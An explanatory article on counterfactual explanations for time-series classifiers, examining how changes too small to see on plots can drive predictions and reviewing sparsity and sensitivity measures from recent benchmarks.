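# Counterfactual explanations that depend on changes too small to see

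## What a counterfactual explanation is and how it is shown

A counterfactual explanation explains a classifier's prediction by comparing the input with an altered version that the classifier assigns to a different class. The reader takes the differences between the two as the reason for the prediction. When the input is a signal such as a heartbeat or a sensor reading, researchers usually draw both versions as lines on one plot. *Benchmarking Counterfactual Interpretability in Deep Learning Models for Time Series Classification* (Kan, Rezaei and Liu, 2024) includes one such plot, of the path of a person's hand over 150 moments. The two lines seem to differ at two points, but the computer had altered all 150 values, nearly all of them by too little to see. Someone who took the plot as an explanation would conclude that the two points made the difference, and couldn't tell from the plot whether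 the other 148 also mattered.

### The definition and the search

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, proposed counterfactuals as a way to explain automated decisions to the people they affect. In their example, a bank refuses an applicant a loan because her income is £30,000, and she learns that she would have got it with £45,000. The general form is that a classifier returned a certain score because certain variables had certain values, and would have returned a different score if those variables had had other values and all the others had stayed the same. Readers can attribute the new outcome to the changes they are shown only if everything else stayed the same. The plot of the hand movement doesn't meet this condition for anyone who reads it by eye, because it includes changes too small to see.

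Such a statement describes how a prediction depends on the facts given to the classifier, without describing the classifier's internal workings. Wachter and colleagues counted this as an advantage, since a modern network can have millions of internal variables, which a layperson would struggle to reason about. They wanted explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better result next time. They also stressed that one decision has many counterfactuals. The applicant might have got the loan with a smaller debt instead of a larger income, and a bank could tell her both.

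To find a counterfactual, they hold the trained classifier fixed and search for the input x̂ that minimises

λ(f(x̂) − ŷ)² + d(x, x̂)

Here x is the input whose prediction needs explaining, and x̂ is the counterfactual. The classifier's score for x̂ is f(x̂), and ŷ is the target score. The first term is the squared difference between these two scores, and the second is the distance between x̂ and x. The number λ sets the weight of the first term relative to the second.

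For the distance, Wachter and colleagues suggest adding up the absolute change in every variable, after dividing each change by that variable's median absolute deviation (MAD), which measures how far values in the data typically lie from their median:

d(x, x̂) = Σₖ |xₖ − x̂ₖ| / MADₖ

Dividing by the deviation makes a change of a given size count for less in a variable that differs a lot between people. If the deviation for income were £10,000, a rise of £15,000 would count as 1.5.

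The choice of λ can change the result. Suppose the bank approves applications that score 0.5 or more, the applicant scores 0.3, the target is 1, and the rise of £15,000 would bring her to 0.5. With λ = 1, the loss is 0.49 if the application stays as it is and 1.75 with the rise, so the search does not make the change. With λ = 10, the losses are 4.9 and 4.0, so the rise is the better option. The search repeats this with a larger λ each time until it reaches an acceptable solution. Wachter and colleagues also start it from several random points and keep the best result, because a single run can get stuck at a poor solution.

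Measuring distance as the sum of absolute changes tends to produce counterfactuals that leave most variables unchanged. Wachter and colleagues valued this because an explanation that mentions few variables is easier to communicate. But the search that altered all 150 values of the hand movement used the same distance.

### What makes a counterfactual good

Researchers judge counterfactuals mainly by four properties: validity, proximity, sparsity and plausibility. A counterfactual is valid if the classifier assigns it to the intended class, so an income of £35,000 fails this test if the bank would still refuse the loan. Proximity is closeness to the original. Incomes of £45,000 and £60,000 would both secure the loan, but £45,000 is closer to the applicant's actual £30,000. Sparsity means that few things change, so a counterfactual that raises only the income is sparser than one that also clears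 a debt and lengthens the applicant's time in her job. A plausible counterfactual resembles real data. An application from a 25-year-old with thirty years of employment might be approved, but it is implausible because no such applicant exists.

A search that optimizes only for validity and proximity can return very implausible counterfactuals. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, their entrance exam score and their race, recorded as 0 or 1. With a plain squared distance, the search set race to 0.3 for one student and to −1.0 for another. When they forced race to be 0 or 1, the search gave a third student a grade average of −1.6.

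### Time series and the GunPoint recordings

A time series is a sequence of measurements taken at successive time steps. Some recordings track several quantities at once, each called a channel. In BasicMotions, one of the collections that Kan and colleagues use, every recording has six channels of 100 steps, so a counterfactual could change up to 600 points. The class is the label that the classifier has to assign, such as "normal" or "infarction" for a heartbeat, or "weekday" or "weekend" for 24 hourly counts of pedestrians in Melbourne's Chinatown.

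The plot described above comes from GunPoint, a standard benchmark dataset with two classes, 50 training series and 150 test series. Each series has one channel and 150 steps, and tracks the horizontal position of an actor's hand. In the Gun-Draw class, the actor starts with both hands at the sides, draws a replica gun from a hip holster, aims at a target for about a second, puts the gun back and lowers the hand. In the Point class, the actor aims an index finger for about a second instead. Judging by this description, the movements differ mainly when the actor draws the gun and returns it to the holster, so a person would expect an explanation to pick out the steps around those moments.

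Validity means the same for a time series as for a loan, but the other properties need adjustment. Delaney, Greene and Keane (2020), in *Instance-based Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series Classification*, measure proximity in three ways: the sum of the absolute changes, the straight-line distance, and the largest change at any single step, which exposes sudden spikes. For sparsity, earlier work on tables recommended changing at most two features, on psychological grounds. Delaney and colleagues consider that limit unworkable for a long series and ask instead that the changes form one unbroken stretch. Many studies nonetheless report sparsity as the share of points that differ from the original, however small the difference. To check plausibility, Delaney and colleagues run programs that flag inputs unlike the training data, while Kan and colleagues measure how far the counterfactual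 lies from training examples in the classifier's internal representation.

### How the main methods build a counterfactual

*What-If Explanations Over Time* (Schlegel and Seidl, 2026) surveys about two dozen methods for time series. Kan and colleagues tested five well-known methods and a baseline that presents the nearest unlike neighbour, the training example of a different class that is closest to the original.

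Wachter's search treats every time step as a separate variable. Its gradient form repeatedly calculates whether raising or lowering the value at each time step would reduce the objective, then moves the values slightly in that direction. Delaney and colleagues instead used the Nelder–Mead procedure, which only compares the objective at a set of trial points, and Kan and colleagues took their version from Delaney's code.

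TSEvo, which Höllig, Kulbach and Thoma published in 2022, runs an evolutionary search. It maintains a population of candidate series, recombines windows from them and mutates them at random, for instance by pasting in a stretch from a training series of another class. It selects the candidates in each generation that best balance a small total change, few changed points and a prediction close to the target.

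Native Guide, the method of Delaney and colleagues, starts from the nearest unlike neighbour. It uses the classifier's internal weights to locate the stretch of the series that influenced the prediction most, and copies the neighbour's values for that stretch into the original. If the class does not change, it lengthens the stretch and tries again. In the worst case it copies the whole neighbour, so it always finds a valid counterfactual.

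CoMTE, by Ates and colleagues, applies to series with several channels. It replaces entire channels of the original with the corresponding channels of a training example from the target class. It tries different swaps to find a small set of channels that is enough to change the prediction.

*Shapelet-Based Counterfactual Explanations for Multivariate Time Series* (Bahri, Boubrahimi and Hamdi, 2022) introduced SETS, a method that uses shapelets, which are short subsequences that recur in the data and are characteristic of a class. SETS first collects the shapelets that occur in only one class. In the series being explained, it then overwrites shapelets of the original class with values from the nearest neighbour in the target class, and inserts target-class shapelets, rescaled to fit, at the times where they usually occur. It changes one channel at a time and combines channels if no single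 one is enough to change the predicted class.

Native Guide, CoMTE and SETS build counterfactuals from real recordings, while Wachter's search can set any value to any number and TSEvo can mutate values at random. This difference matters for how much their results depend on tiny changes.

### Lists, lines and images

How a counterfactual is shown depends on the kind of data. For a loan decision, the natural form is a sentence or a short list of old and new values, and Wachter and colleagues present their law-school results in a table of this kind. For a time series, the counterfactual is usually plotted over the original. Delaney and colleagues imagine a cardiologist seeing a patient's normal heartbeat in one colour and, in another, the part of a heart-attack signal that departs from it. A photograph and its counterfactual are shown side by side.

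Opinions differ on how well plots show counterfactuals. Delaney and colleagues find them easier to visualise for time series than for tables. Schlegel and Seidl write that the lines of a time series are often incomprehensible to users and harder to take in than an image, and they treat conveying what has changed as an open problem.

Unlike a picture, a list can print every change, however small. A rise in income from £30,000 to £30,001 takes up as much space as a rise to £45,000. Rounding can still hide small changes, though. In the first row of the law-school table, the exam score is 39.0 both before and after, so readers cannot tell whether the search changed it by a few hundredths or not at all. More decimal places would show which.

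A list of changes is too long to be practical for time series. A GunPoint counterfactual would need up to 150 entries, and one for the Heartbeat collection, with 61 channels of 405 steps, up to 24,705. Time series counterfactuals are therefore shown as plots, which fit all the values into one view but are less precise. A plot has a limited height and its lines have a thickness, so two values that differ by less than that thickness overlap. As Kan and colleagues point out, small changes that would appear in a list can be invisible in a plot, and the reader then interprets the counterfactual by the visible changes alone.

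With images, the eye often misses changes that a screen can reproduce. If the brightness of every pixel shifts slightly, a person comparing the two pictures will still call them identical. Wachter and colleagues observed from the start that, under a suitable distance, searching for the nearest image with a different label is the same as searching for an adversarial example, an input altered so slightly that a person would still give it the original label but the classifier gets it wrong. They wanted more research into what separates real images from unreal ones before anyone relied on counterfactuals for pictures.

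Software can make the changes easier to see by marking them. The library that Schlegel and Seidl provide with their survey draws overlays with the modified regions highlighted. Someone must still choose how large a difference counts as a modification, because a program that shaded every time step where the value differed would shade the whole GunPoint plot.

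## When a change is too small to see

### Counting changed points

To say which changes in a plot are invisible, someone has to choose a size below which a change does not count. The usual measure of sparsity, which researchers call L₀, has no such limit. For a recording with N channels of T steps each, Kan and colleagues define it as

L₀(x, x̂) = 1/(N × T) · Σᵢ 𝟙(xᵢ ≠ x̂ᵢ)

The sum runs over every point i in every channel, and 𝟙 equals 1 where the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The result is the share of points that the search changed, from 0 for none to 1 for all. A difference in the tenth decimal place counts as much as one that spans the whole plot. In the GunPoint example, L₀ is 1.00, although a reader can see a difference at only two of the 150 points.

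Kan and colleagues therefore propose a second measure, which counts a change only if it reaches a threshold:

ThreshL₀(x, x̂) = 1/(N × T) · Σᵢ 𝟙(|xᵢ − x̂ᵢ| ≥ τ · range(x))

Here range(x) is the highest value in the original minus the lowest, and τ is a fraction, set at 0.25%. If a series runs from −1 to 3, its range is 4 and the threshold is 0.01. A change from 1.200 to 1.205 then counts as invisible, and a change from 1.20 to 1.25 counts as visible.

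For the GunPoint example, the reported ThreshL₀ is 0.01, which is 2/150 rounded to two decimals. The formula in the paper omits the division by N × T and would give 2, so the version above includes the division to match the reported value.

Kan and colleagues describe another GunPoint counterfactual in their appendix. The lines visibly differ at steps 50 and 82, L₀ is again 1.0, and ThreshL₀ is 0.013. They used a stricter threshold for this example, 0.1% of the range, and each of the other 148 changes was smaller than that.

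The choice of measure affects how methods compare. A search that alters every value slightly gets the worst possible L₀. But on ThreshL₀, Wachter's search ranked slightly ahead of TSEvo across 20 single-channel datasets, even though only TSEvo tries to limit the number of changed points. Neither measure shows whether the tiny changes affect the prediction, so that has to be tested separately.

### Where the 0.25% comes from

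If a plotted series spans 400 pixels from its lowest to its highest value, the threshold of 0.25% of the range is one pixel. A smaller change moves the line by less than a pixel, so the original and counterfactual lines overlap almost completely.

Kan and colleagues justify their value of 0.25% with a larger picture. The plotting package matplotlib makes figures 4.8 inches high by default, which is 1,440 pixels at 300 dots per inch, and they give the default line width as 2 pixels. They reason that lines will overlap if they differ by less than 0.25%, or about 4 pixels. They call the choice relatively conservative because people tend to prefer bolder lines, which would hide larger differences.

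This is not quite right, because a quarter of a percent of 1,440 pixels is 3.6 pixels, and two 2-pixel-wide lines whose centers are 3.6 pixels apart have a gap of 1.6 pixels. But matplotlib sets line widths in points, and its default of 1.5 points is about 2 pixels only at 100 dots per inch. At 300 dots per inch the same line is about 6 pixels wide, so the lines do overlap. Margins and axis labels also take up part of the figure's height, which brings the lines closer together. The threshold is therefore reasonable for a default plot, though for a somewhat different reason from the one in the appendix.

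Readers may still be able to tell overlapping lines apart. On the 400-pixel plot, a change of 0.25% leaves half of a 2-pixel line uncovered, and a careful reader might notice a thin edge in the second colour. The lines separate fully only at 0.5% of the range. The argument for 0.25% is based on how software draws lines, and experiments with readers would be needed to establish what people notice. Schlegel and Seidl observe that research on counterfactuals for time series has focused more on algorithms than on users. They also note growing recognition that user studies are needed, for instance to learn whether clinicians find such explanations useful.

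### Counting changed stretches

Researchers count segments, which are runs of neighbouring points that all changed, to check whether the changes form a few unbroken stretches. Tiny changes distort this count too, but in the opposite direction, by making the score look better. A counterfactual that alters every point has a single segment as long as the series, which is the best possible score. The appendix example gets this score even though its visible changes are in two separate places, at steps 50 and 82.

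Kan and colleagues apply the same threshold here and count only runs of visible changes. In this example, this should give two segments, since the two points are 32 steps apart. The appendix gives the corrected count as one, which looks like a slip because the same passage describes two locations of change.

The threshold creates a new problem for methods that copy long stretches from real recordings. In one GunPoint example, the counterfactual is the nearest unlike neighbour, so every value comes from another recording. The two recordings happen to be almost equal at a few points. The threshold treats these points as unchanged, so one continuous replacement is counted as three segments.

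To fix this, Kan and colleagues ignore gaps of up to 1% of the series length, assuming that people would still see a single segment. The segment count for the nearest unlike neighbour then returns to one. The tolerance is 1.5 steps for a GunPoint series, 27 steps for HandOutlines (2,709 steps per series) and less than one step for Chinatown (24 steps per series).

A segment is still split when the original and the counterfactual nearly coincide for a longer stretch. In another GunPoint example, Native Guide replaced the whole peak of the movement with values from the neighbour. The two peaks were similar for a while near the top, so the segment count was two even with the tolerance. A reader of the plot would probably also see two separate changes, so the count matches what the plot shows even though the method made only one replacement.

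For some data, the number of segments is the wrong measure. Kan and colleagues mention the Earthquakes dataset, in which isolated peaks represent geological activity and all other values are zero. A good explanation might have to change several separate peaks. By contrast, *From Prototypes to Sparse ECG Explanations* (2025) describes a method for electrocardiograms that discards any change shorter than 10 samples, because scattered or isolated changes lack clinical meaning. This threshold applies to duration, so the method would discard a change to a single point, however large.

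*Multi-SpaCE* (2025) argues for measuring sparsity and the number of segments together. It normalises the two and averages them, and a score near 0 is best. Without a size threshold, tiny changes would make this average hard to interpret. A search that altered all 150 points of a GunPoint series would score worst on sparsity and close to best on the number of segments, because the altered points form one segment. The average would be around 0.5, even if a reader could see only two changes.

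### Images and tables

A threshold of 0.25% is too low for images. An ordinary 8-bit image stores the brightness of each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the smallest possible change is 1/255 of the full range, or about 0.4%. ThreshL₀ would therefore count every stored change as visible, although hardly anyone would notice if a pixel went from 120 to 121. The right threshold for an image also depends on more than the size of the change at each pixel.

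Very small changes can also disappear when a program saves the image. Search methods usually work with fractional values, so a search might raise a pixel from 120 to 120.3. When the program rounds to whole numbers, the pixel returns to 120. If every change is this small, the saved image is identical to the original, so the classifier must give both the same class.

Rounding limits which changes a reader can see in a table. *FCx* (2026), which presents a method for data given as lists of features, measures sparsity as the number of features that differ at all. But the exam score of 39.0 in the law-school table could stand for anything from 38.95 to 39.05, so the table could hide a change of almost 0.1. In a column whose values span 40 points, 0.1 is 0.25% of the range.

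Rounding can hide a larger change and show a smaller one. In the table, a change from 38.96 to 39.04 disappears because both values round to 39.0, but a change from 39.04 to 39.06, a quarter of the size, appears as a step from 39.0 to 39.1.

### Where the threshold and the eye disagree

ThreshL₀ is based on the size of the change at each point separately. Readers see whole lines, and some patterns of change are easier or harder to see than you would expect from the size of the individual changes.

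Suppose a search raises all 150 points of a series by 0.2% of the range. Every change is below the threshold, so ThreshL₀ is 0. On the 400-pixel plot, the counterfactual lies 0.8 pixels above the original, and the pair looks like one slightly thick line, so a ThreshL₀ of 0 roughly matches what a viewer sees. But the changes add up to 30% of the range, the same total as one large spike, so a classifier that responds to the average level could still react.

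Fine jitter is a harder case. If the search alternately raises and lowers successive points by 0.2%, ThreshL₀ is still 0, but neighbouring points move 0.4% relative to each other, or 1.6 pixels. On a flat stretch of the recording, this could make a smooth line slightly rough, and a reader might notice the texture without being able to identify any single change. In a recording that is already noisy, the same jitter would probably be invisible.

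Steep slopes have the opposite effect, because they can hide changes well above the threshold. Suppose part of a series falls by 10% of its range at each step, and the plot is 400 pixels high and 4 pixels wide per step. The line drops 40 pixels for every 4 it moves to the right. If the search raises all the points on this slope by 1% of the range, each point moves up by 4 pixels. But the original and changed lines are nearly vertical, so the distance between them, measured at right angles to them, is only about 0.4 pixels. ThreshL₀ counts all these changes as visible although the lines almost coincide. This matters for GunPoint, where the hand moves quickly up to the aiming position and back down.

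Plotting a long recording can hide even larger changes. Each series in EigenWorms, one of the collections Kan and colleagues describe, has 17,894 steps. On a plot 900 pixels wide, about 20 steps share each column of pixels. If the signal swings up and down within those 20 steps, the line fills the column from top to bottom, and a change at one step can disappear inside the filled area.

Whether a change is visible also depends on the scale of the plot. If a reader zooms in until a fifth of the original's range fills the 400 pixels, a change of 0.25% of the full range becomes 5 pixels high and is easy to see. If the counterfactual contains a spike so tall that the plot has to cover twice the original's range, the same change shrinks to half a pixel. The formula gives the same result in both cases because it uses only the range of the original.

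The formula uses one range for the whole recording, which causes a related problem when the recording has several channels. Suppose one channel spans 100 units and another spans 0.2. The threshold is then 0.25 units, which is more than the second channel's span. The search could replace that channel's highest value with its lowest, and ThreshL₀ would not count the change. But software often draws each channel in its own panel with its own scale, as Schlegel and Seidl's library can, and there the change would span the full height of the panel. Calculating the range separately for each channel would fix this.

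Besides overlays, the library can put the results of several methods side by side. The threshold of 0.25% makes sense only for lines on the same axes, where any gap shows directly. When the original and the counterfactual are in separate panels, the reader has to compare heights from memory or by looking back and forth. A difference of 2 pixels that shows as a coloured edge in an overlay would be very hard to find this way. A threshold for separate panels should therefore be higher, but how much higher depends on people's eyesight and memory and can't be worked out from pixel counts.

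The threshold is still useful despite these cases, because it is a simple rule that anyone can apply in the same way and it removes the most obvious error in L₀. But a value of τ describes visibility only for a particular kind of plot, so a study that reports ThreshL₀ should also report how large the plot is, how thick the lines are and whether they overlap.

### How recent studies report sparsity

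Several studies and software libraries from 2025 and 2026 still define sparsity by the number of changed points, without mentioning a minimum size. *TriShGAN* (2025), which presents a method for multichannel series, uses the L₀ count of modified time steps and signals. The measures in Schlegel and Seidl's library include the number of modified points and the number and length of modified segments. The tscf-eval library's documentation, *Source code for tscf_eval.evaluator.metrics.core*, describes sparsity as the "fraction of features changed".

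The results in *IMFACT* (Schlegel, Rakuschek and colleagues, 2026) show how uninformative such a count can be. The method splits a signal into oscillations of different speeds, then replaces them one at a time with the corresponding oscillations from a nearest unlike neighbour until the class changes. Each oscillation runs through the whole recording, so even one replacement alters nearly every point.

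They compared IMFACT with Wachter's search, Native Guide and Glacier, which searches in a compressed representation of the series. They used 50 test recordings from each of two datasets, one of vibrations in a drive system and one of the wing beats of fruit flies. The share of points that differed was as follows.

| Method | Drive system | Fruit flies |
|---|---|---|
| Wachter's search | 99.997% | 100.000% |
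| Glacier | 99.961% | 99.984% |
| IMFACT | 100.000% | 99.976% |
| Native Guide | 58.974% | 54.534% |

Apart from Native Guide, which copies only part of the neighbour, the methods are practically tied at 100%, but their counterfactuals differ considerably. On the drive-system data, the average straight-line distance from the original was 8.8 for Glacier and 18.9 for IMFACT. When Schlegel and colleagues compared 19 configurations of their own method on each dataset, all of them changed at least 99.9% of the points, and the table for that comparison omits the percentage. Counting only changes above a threshold might have separated these methods, because it would distinguish a point that moved by a tenth of the range from one that moved by a millionth.

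Schlegel and Seidl found a similar pattern in their experiments. Evolutionary methods altered as little as 10% of a series, while unconstrained optimisation could modify more than 70% of the points, though by very small amounts. A plain count of modified points doesn't show how small those changes were.

Other studies report only distances. In *Scalable Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series via Policy Learning*, Li, Hosseinzadeh and colleagues (2026) train a network to propose counterfactuals in a compressed form, which a decoder turns back into full series. They explain that decoding inevitably spreads the changes over many time steps. They report the sum of the absolute changes, the straight-line distance and the largest single change, but no measure of sparsity. The sum is the same for one change of 30% of the range as for 150 changes of 0.2%. The largest change is more useful, because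 if it is below the threshold, every change is invisible. If it is above the threshold, at least one change is visible, but we can't tell how many others are.

Some studies do allow for small differences. *Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series Should be Human-Centered and Temporally Coherent* (Chukwu, Schouten and colleagues, 2025) treats two values as equal if they differ by no more than 0.001. It also divides the series into ten equal parts and compares the average of each part. Averaging would cancel most of the fine jitter described above, but a uniform drift would shift every average by its full amount. *Counterfactual Explanation for Auto-Encoder Based Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) includes a minimum "significant change" in its sparsity measure. *From Prototypes to Sparse ECG Explanations* deals with small differences while building the counterfactual. It starts from a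 real recording of the target class and ranks the points by how much that recording differs from the one being explained, with double weight near the main peak of each heartbeat. It first copies only a small share of the highest-ranked points, such as the top 10%, so it tends to leave out the smallest differences.

Different ways of counting changed points can give opposite results for the same counterfactual. Suppose a search raises every point by 0.005 in a series with a range of 4. All of the points changed under a plain count, and also under a count with a tolerance of 0.001. Kan and colleagues' threshold for this series is 0.01, so none of the points changed by their measure. Readers can therefore compare sparsity scores from two studies only if both studies state the threshold and the scale of the data.

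## Testing a counterfactual by removing the invisible changes

Kan and colleagues test whether the tiny changes affect the prediction by removing them. They restore the original value wherever the counterfactual differs from it by too little to see, then classify the result. If the prediction stays in the new class, the visible changes were enough, and the invisible ones only worsen the L₀ score. If it reverts to the original class, the plot is misleading, because the changes readers can see do not produce the new prediction.

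### The steps of the test

The test requires the original x, the counterfactual x̂, the classifier and the threshold τ, again 0.25% of the original's range.

1. Calculate the size of the change at every point, |xᵢ − x̂ᵢ|.
2. Where the change is at least τ · range(x), keep the counterfactual's value.
3. At all other points, restore the original's value. The result is the visible-only version, x′.
4. Classify x′.
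5. Set Sens to 1 if x′ and x̂ receive different classes, and to 0 if they receive the same class.

In symbols:

x′ᵢ = x̂ᵢ if |xᵢ − x̂ᵢ| ≥ τ · range(x), and x′ᵢ = xᵢ otherwise

Sens = 𝟙(f(x′) ≠ f(x̂))

Here f is the predicted class, whereas in Wachter's formula it was a score. Sens is short for sensitivity, and a counterfactual with Sens = 1 is sensitive to its invisible changes.

The visible-only version differs from the counterfactual by less than the threshold at every point, so if the threshold suits the plot, the two lines look the same. Sens = 1 then means that the classifier assigns different classes to two curves that a reader cannot tell apart, and only one of them is a valid counterfactual.

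If every change reaches the threshold, there is nothing to restore, so x′ equals x̂ and Sens is 0. If no change reaches it, the plot would appear to contain a single line, x′ equals x, and Sens is 1 for every valid counterfactual.

With more than two classes, the visible-only version x′ can also belong to a third class. In ShapesAll, a benchmark dataset with 60 classes, the original might belong to class 4, the counterfactual to class 9 and x′ to class 23. Sens would be 1 because x′ and the counterfactual belong to different classes, even though the visible changes did move the series out of class 4. A study of such data should therefore report the class of x′ as well as Sens.

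The test requires one extra classification and no access to the classifier's internal workings. The classification takes very little time compared with the search for a counterfactual. With one of the benchmark's networks, Wachter's search took 73 seconds on average to produce a counterfactual for a BasicMotions recording, and TSEvo took two minutes.

### A worked example

For example, a linear classifier multiplies each of the 150 values in a series by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and assigns the intended class if the total is above 0. The original series has a range of 4, so the threshold for a visible change is 0.01. The original scores −1.0, so a counterfactual has to raise the score by more than 1.0 to reach the intended class.

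Suppose the search changes two points by 0.5 each, an eighth of the range. Both have a weight of 0.7, so each change adds 0.35 to the score and together they add 0.70. The search also changes the other 148 points by 0.005 each, always in the direction that raises the score. Their weights have a size of 0.5, so each change adds only 0.0025, but together they add 0.37.

| Version | Calculation | Score | Predicted class |
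|---|---|---|---|
| Original | | −1.00 | original |
| Counterfactual | −1.00 + 0.70 + 0.37 | +0.07 | intended |
| Visible-only version | −1.00 + 0.70 | −0.30 | original |

The counterfactual is valid and the visible-only version is not, so Sens is 1. On a plot 400 pixels high, each of the 148 small changes moves the line by half a pixel. ThreshL₀ is 2/150, or 0.013, which is an excellent score. A reader would conclude that the two visible changes alone change the class, but they cover only 70% of the distance to the boundary.

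No single invisible change is responsible for the result. Undoing one of them lowers the score from 0.07 to 0.0675, and the counterfactual stays valid. Lowering the score to zero would require restoring 28 of the 148 values.

### A counterfactual that depends on one invisible change

Kan and colleagues describe a real case in their appendix. TSEvo produced a counterfactual for a GunPoint series that appears to alter the falling edge of the movement and another stretch at the end. It also alters step 35 by too little to see. When Kan and colleagues restored the original value at step 35, the classifier returned to its original prediction. Someone studying the plot would look for the explanation in the two visible changes and have no reason to consider step 35.

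A single value decides the outcome here, unlike in the linear example. A change below the threshold can decide it only if the counterfactual barely crossed the boundary or if the classifier reacts very strongly to that one step. Kan and colleagues don't report the scores or the exact size of the change, so we can't tell which was the case.

They also describe restoring only this value, whereas the full test restores all invisible changes at once. The two procedures are identical if step 35 was the only invisible change. Otherwise, restoring the others too could have moved the score in either direction. Restoring values one at a time is still a useful follow-up when Sens is 1, because it separates cases like this one, where a reader could be told which step matters, from cases like the linear example, where the effect is spread over the whole series.

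### Applying only the invisible changes

Sens tests whether the visible changes alone are enough to flip the prediction, but not whether the invisible ones are. An extension of the published test would check this by keeping the counterfactual's value wherever the change is below the threshold and restoring the original's value everywhere else. This invisible-only version, x″, looks just like the original on the plot. In the worked example it scores −1.00 + 0.37 = −0.63, so it stays in the original class. The visible changes alone don't flip the prediction either, so the counterfactual needs both sets.

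Running both tests on a valid counterfactual can give four outcomes. The table illustrates them with the same linear classifier, varying how much each of the two sets of changes contributes.

| What flips the class alone | Visible-only score | Invisible-only score | Sens | What the plot shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the visible changes | −1.00 + 1.20 = +0.20 | −1.00 + 0.37 = −0.63 | 0 | Changes that are enough to flip the class |
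| Either set | −1.00 + 1.20 = +0.20 | −1.00 + 1.11 = +0.11 | 0 | Changes that are enough, but not the only ones that are |
| Only the invisible changes | −1.00 + 0.20 = −0.80 | −1.00 + 1.11 = +0.11 | 1 | Changes that the classifier did not need, without those that flipped the class |
| Neither set | −1.00 + 0.70 = −0.30 | −1.00 + 0.37 = −0.63 | 1 | Part of what the classifier needed |

The extension distinguishes outcomes that have the same value of Sens. When the visible changes and the invisible changes are each enough to flip the class, Sens is 0 and the counterfactual passes the published test. A reader would be right to conclude that the visible changes flip the class, but the invisible changes alone would also flip it, even though the resulting series looks identical to the original. Such a series is an adversarial example if a person would still give it the original label, and a developer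 would want to know about it.

When Sens is 1, the reverse test shows how far the plot is from a correct explanation. If neither the visible nor the invisible changes are enough on their own to change the prediction, the visible changes are part of the explanation but incomplete. If the invisible changes are enough on their own, the visible ones may be irrelevant by-products of the search.

With a linear classifier, the contributions add up, so the counterfactual's score equals the visible-only score plus the invisible-only score, minus the original's score: −0.30 − 0.63 + 1.00 = 0.07. This need not hold for a neural network. For example, a network might react to a peak only when the average level of the series is slightly raised. Adding the peak or raising the level alone would leave the score at −1.0, but doing both would flip the class. Neither set of changes would be enough by itself,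 as before, but the scores would show that the sets work only in combination. A study that runs the two tests should therefore report the scores along with the classes.

### The benchmark

Kan and colleagues measured Sens in a benchmark of six methods: Wachter's search, TSEvo, Native Guide, CoMTE, SETS and the nearest unlike neighbour. They chose methods that had available code and could explain classifiers written in the neural network library PyTorch. They took 20 single-channel and 13 multichannel datasets from two public archives, and reported results for 10 of the multichannel ones. For the single-channel datasets, they preferred popular ones on which classifiers do well, and covered all nine categories in the single-channel archive, from heartbeats to electricity use.

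Kan and colleagues explained the predictions of three kinds of classifier. A fully convolutional network slides short filters along the series. InceptionTime is a more elaborate convolutional network that combines filters of several lengths. A multilayer perceptron connects every time step directly to the units of its first layer, without filters. Two networks of the same design can differ a lot in accuracy, so they trained each up to five times and kept the most accurate network, or the first to reach 95% of the accuracy that earlier work had reported.

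The target was always the classifier's second most likely class, and each method could stop when the score for that class reached 0.5. Kan and colleagues raised λ in Wachter's search from the default of 0.1 to 10, because the search typically needs a much higher value to find valid counterfactuals. Wachter's search and TSEvo were slow, so on datasets with more than 160 test series, Kan and colleagues ran both on the same sample of 160, with the classes in their original proportions. They chose 160 by trying increasingly large samples on their largest dataset until the average results for Native Guide stabilized.

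Some combinations were impossible or took too long. If a method spent more than an hour on each of ten series in a row, Kan and colleagues gave up on it for that dataset. The comparisons that remained were these:

| Data | Classifier | Datasets | Methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-channel | Fully convolutional network | 20 | Nearest unlike neighbour, Native Guide, SETS, Wachter's search, TSEvo |
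| Single-channel | InceptionTime | 19 | The same five |
| Single-channel | Multilayer perceptron | 19 | The same without Native Guide |
| Multichannel | All three | 10 | Nearest unlike neighbour, CoMTE, SETS, TSEvo |

CoMTE needs several channels and Native Guide handles only one. Native Guide also needs a map of influential time steps, which a multilayer perceptron doesn't provide. Wachter's search ran out of time on every HandOutlines series with InceptionTime and the multilayer perceptron, so Kan and colleagues dropped that dataset for both models. The search also ran out of time on 6 of the 13 multichannel datasets, and they left it out of the multichannel comparison, so the benchmark doesn't measure how sensitive its counterfactuals are when a series has several channels. They then removed Heartbeat and NATOPS, where SETS timed out, and EigenWorms, where TSEvo did.

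### Which methods did well

On the single-channel datasets, the nearest unlike neighbour and SETS ranked well on sensitivity, while Wachter's search and TSEvo ranked poorly. On the multichannel datasets, the nearest unlike neighbour, CoMTE and SETS ranked well, and the only other method compared was TSEvo. Kan and colleagues do not comment on Native Guide's sensitivity.

The researchers expected the poor result for Wachter's search because many of its changes are invisible, but the result for TSEvo surprised them. They suspect methods that copy real data make fewer invisible changes and produce counterfactuals farther from the decision boundary.

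On the single-channel datasets, the sensitivity ranking is almost the reverse of the ThreshL₀ ranking, where Wachter's search and TSEvo did best and SETS did poorly. The methods that appear to change the fewest points therefore have the least reliable plots. Comparing methods by ThreshL₀ alone would favor counterfactuals that are more likely to fail the removal test, so the two measures should be used together.

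The benchmark does not show how often counterfactuals fail, because Kan and colleagues report average ranks, in both the main text and the appendix, rather than the share of counterfactuals that were sensitive. Five methods with shares of 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5% on every dataset would get the same ranks as five with shares of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. A user could almost ignore the problem in the first case, but in the second, most plots from the worst methods would be misleading.

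Ranks can also depend on very few counterfactuals when a test set is small. StandWalkJump has 15 test recordings, so one more sensitive counterfactual raises a method's share by almost 7 percentage points and could change its rank. In a sample of 160, it would raise the share by 0.6 points.

The good result for SETS also needs some caution because the formula for Sens does not require the counterfactual to be valid. If a search fails and x̂ remains in the original class, x′ will usually be in that class too, and Sens will be 0. A method that often fails would therefore appear very reliable. SETS often fails. On some single-channel datasets, such as Computers, it found no usable shapelets for certain classes and could not produce a valid counterfactual for any series aimed at them. On some multichannel datasets, it produced only a few valid ones.

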